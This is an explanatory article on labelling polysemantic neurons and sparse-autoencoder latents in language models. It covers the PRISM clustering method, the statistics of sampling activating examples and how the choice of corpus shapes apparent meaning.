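# Describing a neuron or dictionary latent with several concepts by clustering its activating examples first

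## Why one label can fail a neuron or dictionary latent

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe what the parts of another neural network respond to. A researcher collects the inputs that activate a part most strongly and asks the model what they have in common. The answer is usually a single sentence. For many parts, no short sentence is accurate because the inputs fall into several unrelated kinds. Some newer methods therefore group similar inputs first and describe each group separately.

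### Activations, latents and activating examples

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token, each neuron computes one number, its activation, which depends on that token and the text before it. GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI model on which much of this work began, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*).

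Researchers also label components that they have built themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that they train on a model's activations. Its first layer turns the vector of activations $x$ at one token into a much longer list of numbers, and its second layer tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises both the error in $\hat{x}$ and the total size of the entries $f_i(x)$, so nearly all entries end up at zero on any given token. Each position $i$ in the list is a latent, $f_i(x)$ is its activation, and $d_i$ is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to about 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer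 than 300 latents were active per token. One latent responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

Neurons and latents pose the same labelling problem, so "unit" here means either one (many papers write "feature"). An activating example is an excerpt on which a unit activates strongly. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts units and their labels, stores these excerpts for GPT-2 small's latents as 17-token windows. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the strongest activation falls on the ninth token, the middle one, in 91.3% of these windows. Here is an invented example for a unit that responds to bridges, with each word counted as one token and the peak in square brackets: "after lunch the whole family crossed the old [bridge] to look at the boats in the harbour".

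### The single-label method

The standard recipe comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023), an OpenAI project. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token and gave them to GPT-4, with the activation values beside the tokens, to write a short description. A model in this role is called the labeller, and a single label is one description meant to cover everything the unit responds to.

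Then came a test. Another instance of GPT-4, the simulator, received the label but not the activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of further excerpts. The label's score is the correlation between prediction and fact:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ is the predicted one, and the bars mark averages over all the tokens in the scoring excerpts. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the true activations, and 0 means they do not track the true activations at all.

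OpenAI reported in its announcement of the same title that the vast majority of labels scored poorly, and that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, roughly a third of one percent, had a label scoring at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number above 0.8 at about 1,700, which is still under 0.6%. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives the average score as about 0.15, and Chen found an average of 0.160 in a sample of 400 neurons.

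Even the best labels often fail to match what activates a neuron. Huang and colleagues took 300 labels that scored above 0.8 and tested each on sentences that fit the label and on sentences that activate the neuron. On average, 64% of the phrases that fit a label activated the neuron (the label's precision), and the label covered only 50% of the phrases that activated it (its recall). A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about a Wednesday evening class. It did not fire on "Thursday" in another sentence, but it did fire in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

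A label can score 0.8 and still miss a lot because the scoring set has only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". Random excerpts rarely contain "2001", so scoring rarely exposes the error, and the label can score perfectly with a precision of one half. Chen's objection also applies to low scores. OpenAI's files list the five top excerpts first, and a rule that predicts activity on the first five, without reading any label, averages 0.227, while GPT-4's simulator averaged 0.160 on the same neurons.

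Poor labelling explains some of the low scores, since OpenAI found that people wrote better labels than GPT-4, but human labels scored low too. Lee and colleagues tried four simpler ways of presenting the excerpts, with GPT-4 as labeller. The average score for random neurons was 0.121 with the original prompt and between 0.119 and 0.124 with the new ones, though their simulator was the weaker GPT-3.5, which may have hidden small gains. OpenAI listed other possible reasons for low scores, including that some neurons represent many distinct concepts and others represent one concept that people have no word for. A poor score alone is therefore weak evidence that a neuron responds to several things.

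### Polysemanticity and superposition

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to one. Each distinct kind of input is one of the unit's senses, much as "bank" has a sense to do with money and another to do with rivers. The classic case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe in *Zoom In* as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these inputs share a hidden property, such as a shape common to bumpers and muzzles, they generated images that excite the neuron. The images showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared shape. They also point out that such neurons make a computation harder to trace, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each has 25 possible readings.

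Superposition is a proposed explanation for this. A network in superposition represents more features, meaning properties of its input, than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks and found that they do this when the features are sparse, that is, rarely present. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some features must overlap, and reading out one of them also picks up a little of those it overlaps with. If overlapping features seldom occur together, the network can represent more of them with little interference. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that the detailed geometry they saw in the toy networks would.

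However, neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if two features each lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own and a rotation would separate them completely. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the overlap of feature directions, not by how single neurons behave. The cause matters less to someone writing labels, because either way the neuron has several senses and the description has to cover them.

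Sparse autoencoders were meant to solve the problem by giving each concept its own latent, but they only partly do. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) took the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech and measured the share common to all four. It was about 38% for the neurons of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, about 18% for the latents of an autoencoder that has some 16,000 of them, and lower still for a larger autoencoder. The measure is coarse, because a latent for legal vocabulary would fire on both nouns and verbs but have one meaning. Still, the overlap rules out a neat one-to-one match between latents and parts of speech.

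Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, report that, across hundreds of autoencoders, the latents that account for most of the activation tend to be the least interpretable, and an average over all latents hides this. They also use a hypothetical latent to show how a test can miss a second sense entirely. The latent fires on about one token in 10,000, at mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles. A randomly drawn validation set will probably contain neither, in which case even a wrong label could not fail the test.

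### Too narrow or too broad

Suppose a neuron fires on oven temperatures in recipes ("bake at [200]") and on moves in chess notation ("Black replied [Nf6]"). A corpus of 100,000 excerpts contains 80 recipes and 20 chess games, and the neuron fires on all 100 of these excerpts and no others.

The neuron may receive the label "oven temperatures in recipes". This covers the most common sense but omits the other, so its precision is perfect and its recall is 0.80. The mistake is easy to make with five excerpts. If each were an independent draw from the 100, the chance that all five were recipes would be $0.8^5$, or about one in three. If recipes activate the neuron more strongly than chess does, the top five will always be recipes. The score may not reflect the omission either, since half of the scoring excerpts come from the top of the same ranking.

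Now suppose the labeller does see both kinds and chooses a label that covers them, such as "numbers and codes made of letters and digits". This label fits all 100 excerpts, but it also fits phone numbers, flight numbers and postcodes. If 2,000 excerpts in the corpus match it, recall is 1 but precision is 0.05, so someone who used the label to predict when the neuron fires would be wrong on 19 of every 20 matching excerpts.

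Such broad labels are common. The Bills paper credits team member Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were "overly broad", and *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* also criticizes the labeller for picking a general category where a specific one would fit. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) attribute the vagueness to the demand for a single description, and argue that vague descriptions make activations harder to predict.

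A labeller can name several concepts in one label. For example, Neuronpedia shows two labels for one unit of GPT-2 small. GPT-4 Turbo described the unit as responding to words indicating personal names or locations. GPT-5 described it as responding to mentions of a particular NBA player and to runs of repeated numerals or patterns resembling ASCII art. Neither label has a score there, so it is hard to say which is more accurate, but the GPT-5 label is in effect two descriptions joined together. A stronger labeller may separate a unit's senses without help some of the time, but only senses that appear among the examples it receives, and it has to sort the examples and describe them in a single step.

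### Sorting examples by similarity

A program can do the sorting beforehand if it has a measure of how alike two texts are. An encoder supplies one. It is a separate model that turns a text into a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers, the text's embedding, and its makers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings $u$ and $v$ agree in direction:

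$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_t u_t v_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t v_t^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors for two recipes should have a similarity close to 1, and those for a recipe and a chess commentary should have a much lower one.

The usual way to get from similarities to groups is k-means, an algorithm that divides a set of points into $k$ clusters, where the user chooses $k$ in advance. For embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$ it looks for clusters $C_1, \dots, C_k$ that make the within-cluster sum of squares small:

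$$J = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert e_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

where $\mu_j$ is the mean of the points in $C_j$. The formula uses straight-line distance and not cosine similarity, but for vectors of length 1 the two agree, because then $\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$.

The algorithm starts from $k$ provisional centres, often points picked at random. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned points, and repeats both steps until no point changes cluster. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12, with $k = 2$ and starting centres at 1 and 2. The first assignment puts 1 in one cluster and the other five numbers in the other. The centres move to 1 and 7.6, which gives $J = 89.2$. The numbers 2 and 3 are now closer to 1, so they join its cluster. The centres then move to 2 and 11, $J$ falls to 4, and no number changes cluster after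 that.

Neither step can raise $J$, so the loop always ends, but an unlucky start can leave it at a division that isn't the best. People commonly run it from several starts and keep the division with the lowest $J$. The loop also returns $k$ clusters whether or not the data contain $k$ groups, so with $k = 5$, even a unit with one sense gets five clusters.

To describe a polysemantic unit, one can embed its activating examples, cluster them, and have the labeller describe each cluster. If a unit activates on both recipes and chess games, the labeller then sees the two groups separately. The idea of splitting a unit into its senses first appeared in vision research, where *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) separated polysemantic neurons in image networks into purer features. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) then clustered activating texts to describe the neurons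 and latents of language models.

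## PRISM step by step: from activations to five descriptions

PRISM, short for Polysemantic FeatuRe Identification and Scoring Method, gives every unit five descriptions instead of one. All it needs from the model is the unit's activations on a large body of text. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* divides the work into three steps:

| Step | Input | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile sampling | Web texts of 512 tokens | Average the unit's activation over each text, then take one text from each of 1,000 narrow bins in the top 1% | 1,000 excerpts |
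| Concept clustering | The 1,000 excerpts | Embed each excerpt and run k-means with $k = 5$ | 5 clusters |
| Cluster labelling | The 20 most activating excerpts of each cluster | Ask a language model for the common pattern | 5 short descriptions |

The paper's opening example is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, the last of the model's 48 layers (numbering starts at 0). When OpenAI released its labels for all of the model's neurons in 2023, it also published lists of interesting-looking neurons, with this one listed as "possibly monosemantic".

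### Collecting 1,000 excerpts

PRISM takes its text from the English training portion of C4, a large, cleaned collection of web pages. It cuts long texts to 512 tokens, pads short ones to the same length, and runs each excerpt through the model. Neuron 3815 produces one activation per token, and PRISM averages these into a single number for the excerpt:

$$f_{\ell,i}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t$$

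Here $x$ is an excerpt (in the autoencoder formula, $x$ was a vector of activations), $\ell$ is the layer, $i$ is the unit's position in that layer, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $a_t$ is the unit's activation on token $t$. For the example neuron, $\ell = 47$ and $i = 3815$. If the unit is a latent, $a_t$ comes from the first layer of the autoencoder, and the rest of the procedure is the same.

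PRISM ranks excerpts by a unit's average activation, whereas OpenAI's recipe ranked them by the highest activation on any single token. PRISM therefore favours texts that keep a unit active over those that activate it briefly. Suppose a neuron reaches 10 on one token of an excerpt and 0 on the other 511. Its average is just under 0.02, so the excerpt ranks below one on which the neuron stays at 0.1 throughout.

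The averages over the whole corpus $D$ form the collection

$$A_{\ell,i} = \{\, f_{\ell,i}(x) \mid x \in D \,\}$$

Let $\mathrm{perc}_q(A_{\ell,i})$ be the value that a fraction $q$ of these averages fall below. At $q = 0.99$, only 1% of excerpts lie above it. PRISM lets $q$ run from 0.99 to 1 in steps of 0.00001. This grid of levels, $Q$, cuts the top 1% into 1,000 bins, and PRISM takes one excerpt from each. The paper writes the resulting sample as

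$$T_{\ell,i} = \{\, \mathrm{perc}_q(A_{\ell,i}) \mid q \in Q \,\}$$

The members of $T_{\ell,i}$ must be excerpts, because the next step embeds them. Taken literally, though, this formula defines $T_{\ell,i}$ as the set of those excerpts' activation values.

In a corpus of ten million excerpts, the top 1% would contain 100,000. Each bin would hold 100 excerpts, of which PRISM would keep one. The 1,000 most activating excerpts would all fall in the top 0.01%, from which PRISM would take only ten. Kopf and colleagues spread the sample out like this to catch a wider range of strong activations. In a separate test, they found that descriptions scored worse when the excerpts came from below the top quarter of activations. To avoid storing and sorting every activation, they estimate the percentiles with the P² algorithm, which updates its estimates as each new value arrives.

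An excerpt can be in the top 1% without activating the unit at all. The invented neuron that fires on recipes and chess games does so in 100 excerpts out of 100,000. The top 1% is 1,000 excerpts, so 900 of them would not activate it. This risk mainly affects latents, which are zero on nearly every token. For their own units, however, Kopf and colleagues compared activations across the top 1% and report that the weakest were rarely a tiny fraction of the strongest, especially in early layers.

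### Sorting the excerpts into five clusters

PRISM embeds the 1,000 excerpts with gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct, an openly available encoder from Alibaba. In the paper's notation, the encoder is a function $e$ that maps each excerpt $x$ to a vector $e(x)$ of $d_e$ numbers, here 1,536. K-means then divides these vectors into

$$\mathcal{C}_{\ell,i} = \{C_1, \dots, C_k\}, \qquad k = 5$$

The average cluster has 200 excerpts, but k-means doesn't force the clusters to be equal in size.

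The encoder receives only the text, with no record of which tokens activated the unit. Clustering therefore groups excerpts that are similar as whole texts, even if the unit responded to a different word in each. This should work well for the recipe and chess neuron, since the two kinds of text have little in common.

This procedure does not quite match the paper's definition of a concept, which is a cluster of token-level inputs that elicit similar activations from a unit. PRISM uses activations to select excerpts, but it then clusters whole excerpts by their embeddings alone. In practice, a PRISM concept is whatever a group of similar texts has in common, on the assumption that this is also what activates the unit.

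### Describing each cluster

For each cluster $C_j$, PRISM selects the $N_s = 20$ excerpts with the highest average activation and passes them to the labeller $G$, which returns a description $s_j$:

$$s_j = G\big(\mathrm{top}_{N_s}(C_j)\big)$$

The labeller in the original experiments was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model. It received 100 of the 1,000 excerpts, 20 at a time. The other 900 affected the result only by helping to determine the cluster boundaries.

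PRISM puts square brackets around a token if its activation is positive and above the 90th percentile for that excerpt, as in this invented line: "bake at [200] degrees for [25] minutes". Because the threshold is set separately for each excerpt, one that activates the unit weakly can have as many brackets as one that activates it strongly. At most 51 of an excerpt's 512 tokens can qualify, and fewer do if the unit is rarely active.

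The prompt begins with an explanation that neurons activate word by word and that an activation can depend only on what came before, so the description must not rely on later words. A list of the bracketed tokens and their activation values comes before the excerpts. The labeller then has to name the common pattern in a phrase shorter than a sentence. It must look for overarching concepts and not list the bracketed words or quote from the texts.

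That last instruction guards against labels that merely repeat the evidence, but it also pushes the labeller towards general terms. Broad labels were one of the faults of the single-label method, and clustering counteracts this only to the extent that each cluster is narrow. PRISM also sends each cluster in a separate request, so the labeller has no information about the other four and can't choose wording that distinguishes the cluster from them.

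The descriptions vary widely. Two of those for GPT-2 small latents are specific enough to test: "Ordinal numbers in a numbered list" and one about a person named Fei who appears in conversations. Another lists teriyaki chicken, a type of sedan, wooden art pieces, leggings and plumbing services. The labeller seems to have found no common pattern and produced a list instead, against its instructions.

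### The result for neuron 3815

PRISM's descriptions of neuron 3815 include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. Kopf and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to several distinct concepts and that the earlier listing was mistaken. The slides for *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* use the term "illusion of monosemanticity" for the general problem that a method allowing only one description makes any unit seem to have one sense.

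The example is weaker evidence of polysemanticity than it looks. The three descriptions cover a kind of word (indefinite articles), a kind of meaning (quantities) and a kind of text (personal experiences), so one token can fit all of them. The word "a" is an indefinite article, begins many expressions of quantity, such as "a few" and "a dozen", and is common in personal stories ("a friend of mine once told me"). A neuron that fired mostly on "a" could plausibly receive all three descriptions and still be close to monosemantic.

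One could tell the two cases apart with texts that fit only one description. If the neuron also fires on "three hundred" in a sentence without an article, it responds to quantities themselves. If it fires on "a" in a dry technical manual but does not fire on personal stories that contain no articles, the descriptions refer to one trigger in different settings. Varied descriptions are therefore a reason to look for several senses, but confirming them takes a further test.

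### Why every unit gets five clusters

PRISM uses $k = 5$ for every unit, including those that have only one sense. Kopf and colleagues argue that a fixed number is a compromise that leaves room for several patterns while keeping the list short enough to read and limiting redundant or incoherent clusters.

If a unit has a single sense, its five descriptions should be much the same. The paper illustrates this with a latent from Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google trained on its Gemma 2 models. All five descriptions of the latent refer to time and differ only in context. PRISM measures this repetition with a polysemanticity score, the average cosine similarity between the embedded descriptions.

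Many cases are less clear. The instructions for the paper's human study include a sample set of five descriptions with a similarity rating of 6 out of 10. Three begin with exclusivity, then mention things like small quantities, limitations or allowances. A fourth is about the duration of contracts, bans and studies. The fifth mixes unrelated topics, including intelligence gathering, growing plants and something "only happening once". All five could describe a unit that fires on the word "only", though the instructions do not identify the unit. It would be hard to tell from the descriptions alone whether the unit has one sense, two or five.

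The number of descriptions therefore doesn't indicate how many senses a unit has. A unit with two senses may get four clusters for the common one and one for the other, and if the second sense is rare, k-means may give it no cluster of its own. If a unit has eight senses, some must be merged or left out. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that with a fixed $k$, the descriptions are a subset of the key concepts and may not include all of them, or even the most important ones.

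### Units covered

Kopf and colleagues applied PRISM to four language models. In two, they described neurons in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the part of each layer that processes each token separately. In the other two, they described latents of autoencoders trained on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

| Model | Unit type | Layers sampled |
|---|---|---|
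| GPT-2 XL | MLP neurons | 0, 20, 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MLP neurons | 0, 20, 30 |
| GPT-2 small | Residual-stream latents | 0, 5, 10 |
| Gemma 2 (Gemma Scope) | Residual-stream latents | 0, 10, 20 |

For the main comparisons, they randomly drew 20 units from each of these layers, choosing only from units that earlier work had already described. This gave 60 units per model, except for GPT-2 small, which had 59. Describing each unit takes about nine minutes of computing, so 60 units take roughly nine hours. Neuron 3815 is not part of this sample because it is in layer 47. It is an example of what PRISM can find, but it does not show how often a randomly chosen neuron gets such varied descriptions.

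### Limits of the procedure

Some units may respond to things that are hard to put into words. Kopf and colleagues mention complex syntactic structures, such as graphs, and steps of an algorithm. The labeller will still return a phrase for such a unit, because the prompt doesn't include the option of reporting no pattern.

The descriptions also depend on the corpus, because PRISM can only report concepts that occur in the texts it samples. It may miss rare patterns and those that appear mainly in other kinds of data. C4 has some large gaps because its makers kept only English pages and, to exclude program code, discarded every page that contained a curly bracket. If a unit responds mainly to JavaScript, PRISM will describe it from the English prose that activates it most.

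Google retired Gemini 1.5 Pro, the original labeller, around the time the main work was complete, so Kopf and colleagues ran their later experiments with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Nobody can now repeat the original labelling step exactly, although the corpus and the encoder are still available. However, the method doesn't depend on that one model. Descriptions for GPT-2 XL scored about the same when Kopf and colleagues generated them with Qwen3 32B, a model with downloadable weights. Two other open models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek R1, did slightly worse.

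The code is public on GitHub. Kopf presented the same three steps in a 2026 talk on *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute to which several of PRISM's authors belong, lists a newer paper on polysemanticity, *The PFAD Not Taken*, by Kirill Bykov, María Bravo, Laura Kopf and Zeynep Akata. Its subtitle refers to "feature affine decomposition", which suggests a different approach from clustering excerpts.

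## Which activating examples are collected

Clustering can only separate senses that occur in the sample. If a neuron fires on recipes and chess games but every collected excerpt is a recipe, k-means will divide the recipes into five groups and none of the descriptions will cover chess, whichever encoder or labeller is used.

### Rules for choosing examples

The simplest rule is to rank all excerpts by activation and keep the top N. OpenAI's single-label recipe did this with N = 5.

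Another option is to collect examples above an activation threshold. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, ran 10,000 web texts through GPT-2 small and kept those that brought a neuron to at least 75% of its maximum activation, stopping at 100 per neuron. Foote kept the first 100 rather than the strongest 100 to include behaviours that occur below the maximum. If the corpus is in no particular order, this is equivalent to randomly sampling the texts above the threshold.

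PRISM's rule, a spread over high percentiles, is close to a random draw from the top 1%, because its 1,000 bins are equally full.

Some single-label methods also sample weak activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of a latent's nonzero activations. A tool called N2G takes up to 16 nonzero activations at random, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*.

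### The arithmetic of a rare sense

One of the GPT-2 small neurons that Foote examined has a common behaviour and a rare one, with examples of the common behaviour outnumbering the others by almost 50 to 1. At exactly 50 to 1, one example in 51 belongs to the rare sense. The chance that $n$ random draws all miss it is

$$P(\text{miss}) = \left(\frac{50}{51}\right)^n$$

| Examples drawn | Chance of missing the rare sense | Expected number of rare examples |
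|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 14% | 2 |
| 1,000 | Less than 1 in 100 million | 20 |

It takes about 150 draws to have a 95% chance of including at least one example of the rare sense, and a single example is easy to mistake for noise. The chance that 100 draws include three or more is only about 31%.

A sample of 1,000 should contain enough examples of a rare sense to form a cluster, but k-means may not separate them from the other examples. If PRISM's 20 excerpts of the rare sense end up in a mixed cluster of 200, the labeller still gets only the 20 most activating excerpts from that cluster. About two of those would show the rare sense if both senses activate the neuron equally strongly, and possibly none would if the rare sense activates it more weakly.

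The 50-to-1 ratio is a rough estimate. Each neuron had at most 100 examples, so only about two could have shown the rare behaviour. That count is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

### Why the strongest examples can be worse than random ones

The table assumes that examples are drawn without regard to activation strength. A top-N rule instead takes the examples with the strongest activations, so it favors senses that activate the unit more strongly.

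Suppose a neuron fires on 5,000 recipes and 100 chess games, and half of the recipes activate it more strongly than any chess game does. The top 2,500 examples are then all recipes, so a sample of the top 20 or 100 would miss chess. A random sample of 100 would include at least one chess game 86% of the time. A larger corpus makes top-N sampling worse, because with ten times as much text, about 25,000 recipes would rank above the first chess game. If chess games activated the neuron most strongly, the top 20 would all be chess games and would omit recipes, which activate it far more often.

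In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) compared rules for sampling examples on more than 500 autoencoder latents. They gave a language model 40 examples and asked for a single label. The same model then used the label to judge which excerpts activate the latent. They drew the activating excerpts for this test evenly from ten levels of activation. The median score was 0.74 for labels based on random examples or on examples from every level, and 0.72 for labels based on top examples. Guessing gives about 0.5.

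This difference is small on average but much larger for some latents. For one latent, the top examples produced a label about buffers that separate or protect things, which missed part of what the latent responds to and scored 0.74. Examples from the whole range produced a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.93.

For another latent, the wider sample produced a worse label. The top examples led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague label about prepositions, articles and possessive words, which scored 0.54. With the wider sample, the labeller had to find one pattern in a mixed set. Clustering might help by separating the food examples from the rest, but Paulo and colleagues did not test that.

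### PRISM's test of different activation levels

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf and colleagues tested lower parts of the activation range by running the method on GPT-2 XL neurons with excerpts from each quarter of the distribution. To score a description, they had a language model write ten texts to fit it and computed the AUC, which is the probability that such a text activates the neuron more than a random control text does (0.5 is chance level). PRISM (max) is the score of the best of a neuron's five descriptions, and PRISM (mean) is their average score.

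| Source of excerpts | PRISM (max) | PRISM (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Top quarter | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Second-highest quarter | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Second-lowest quarter | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Bottom quarter | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Descriptions of other neurons, assigned at random | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The last row is the right baseline for PRISM (max), because the best of five wrong descriptions will usually beat 0.5 by chance. Descriptions from the top quarter score 0.20 above this baseline, those from the middle quarters 0.09, and those from the bottom quarter 0.04. The 95% confidence intervals for the bottom quarter (0.61 to 0.77) and for random descriptions (0.56 to 0.74) overlap heavily. One of the middle figures may be a misprint, because the interval for the second-highest quarter (0.63 to 0.79) is centred on 0.71 rather than on the reported score.

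The tie between the top 1% and the top quarter suggests that PRISM's exact cutoff matters little for the score. It is weaker evidence about which senses each sample contains, because the labeller read only the 20 most activating excerpts per cluster in both cases.

The low scores at lower activation levels are hard to interpret because AUC is higher for descriptions of texts that activate the neuron strongly. Texts that fit a perfect description of the excerpts between the 25th and 50th percentiles should activate the neuron more strongly than 25% to 50% of ordinary texts do. If the control texts are also ordinary, the AUC will be about 0.375, which is worse than chance. The test can therefore show that strong activations yield descriptions of what activates a neuron strongly, but it can't rule out that the neuron has other senses at lower levels.

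### How the corpus changes the apparent meaning

The sample also depends on which texts are available. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied this in BERT, an earlier Google language model. The researchers used sentences from four datasets: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random selection from Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron they studied, they looked at the ten most activating sentences in a dataset.

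Neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to have a different meaning in each collection. Its top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from the question-answering passages described historical events and often began with a date. Those from the novels described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each set looked coherent, so a researcher with only one dataset could have been confident in an incomplete description.

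To check that they weren't imagining these patterns, Bolukbasi and colleagues mixed in sets of random sentences without telling the annotators which sets were random. Two annotators judged each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-ten sets, compared with 14% of the random ones. Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

That doesn't mean a typical neuron has 2.5 senses. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the top-ten sets for random directions that don't correspond to single neurons in BERT's activation space. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together and each dataset mostly occupying its own region, so the far end of almost any direction can contain a group of similar sentences. They also checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation. It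 did for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets.

They advise using several datasets, but pooling them before ranking may not help. When they compared a neuron's top ten activations in two datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, a pooled top ten would come entirely from one dataset. Sampling each dataset separately avoids this.

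The choice of corpus can determine whether a latent has any activating examples. Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens from RedPajama, a large web-based collection, through a Gemma 2 autoencoder with 131,000 latents, and 15% of the latents never activated. When they used the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% did not activate.

Similar corpora can also give different results. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored single labels for latents of two language models. Under the simulation test, the ten best-scoring latents on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than chance would predict, although both corpora are general web text. A new random draw from the same corpus also reshuffled the rankings. The labels stayed similar by the paper's embedding measures, so much of this instability may come from the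 scoring examples rather than the labels.

### Concepts at different activation levels

A neuron might activate strongly on one concept and moderately on another. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, looked for this pattern using texts with known categories, such as news stories about world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology. They use "neuron" to mean a single entry in a layer's output vector. They found that a neuron's activations within each category formed roughly a bell curve, and that the centre of the curve often differed between categories.

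In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, neuron 1525 is mainly associated with science and technology. Stories near the middle of its range for that category are about computer chips. Those near the top mix technology with business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi. One near the bottom is about genetic changes that turned mice into marathon runners. A language model identified these themes after being told the category labels and each story's position in the range, so it was not a blind assessment.

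Haider and colleagues also tested the ranges by assigning each category the range within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean and setting neurons to zero only when their activations fell inside it. In GPT-2 with news stories, this reduced accuracy on the target category by 85 percentage points, almost as much as switching the same neurons off completely (87 points). Accuracy on the other categories fell by 6 points instead of 16, although the model's confidence on them fell slightly more. The ranges therefore carry some information about the category.

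They often overlap, however. For Llama on a dataset of emotions, 42% of the comparisons between categories had more than 75% overlap, and only 4% had less than 25%. Overlap was much lower for BERT on a dataset of encyclopedia topics, where 86% of comparisons had less than 25%. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that ranges cannot fully separate a neuron's concepts.

When concepts differ in their average activation, a sample of high activations can miss even a common concept. Suppose a neuron responds to two equally common concepts, A and B, whose activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A averages 6 and B averages 3. The top 1% of activations begins at about 8.05, which is five standard deviations above B's mean. A random sample of 1,000 from that top 1% has only about a 1% chance of containing any examples of B. If B averages 5 instead, the two distributions overlap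 heavily, but B still makes up only about 5% of the sample.

Research on image networks suggests that these weaker activations matter. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest range of activations accounts for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each neuron's activations into ranges by strength and labelled every range. Earlier methods had used only the top 0.5%. In a follow-up, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), masking lower ranges changed the network's predictions about as much as masking the highest one. But the very weakest activations were much less informative, because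 most neurons received the same labels there, often colours and backgrounds such as "sky or blue".

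## What is embedded: the text, the unit's input, or the path to the unit

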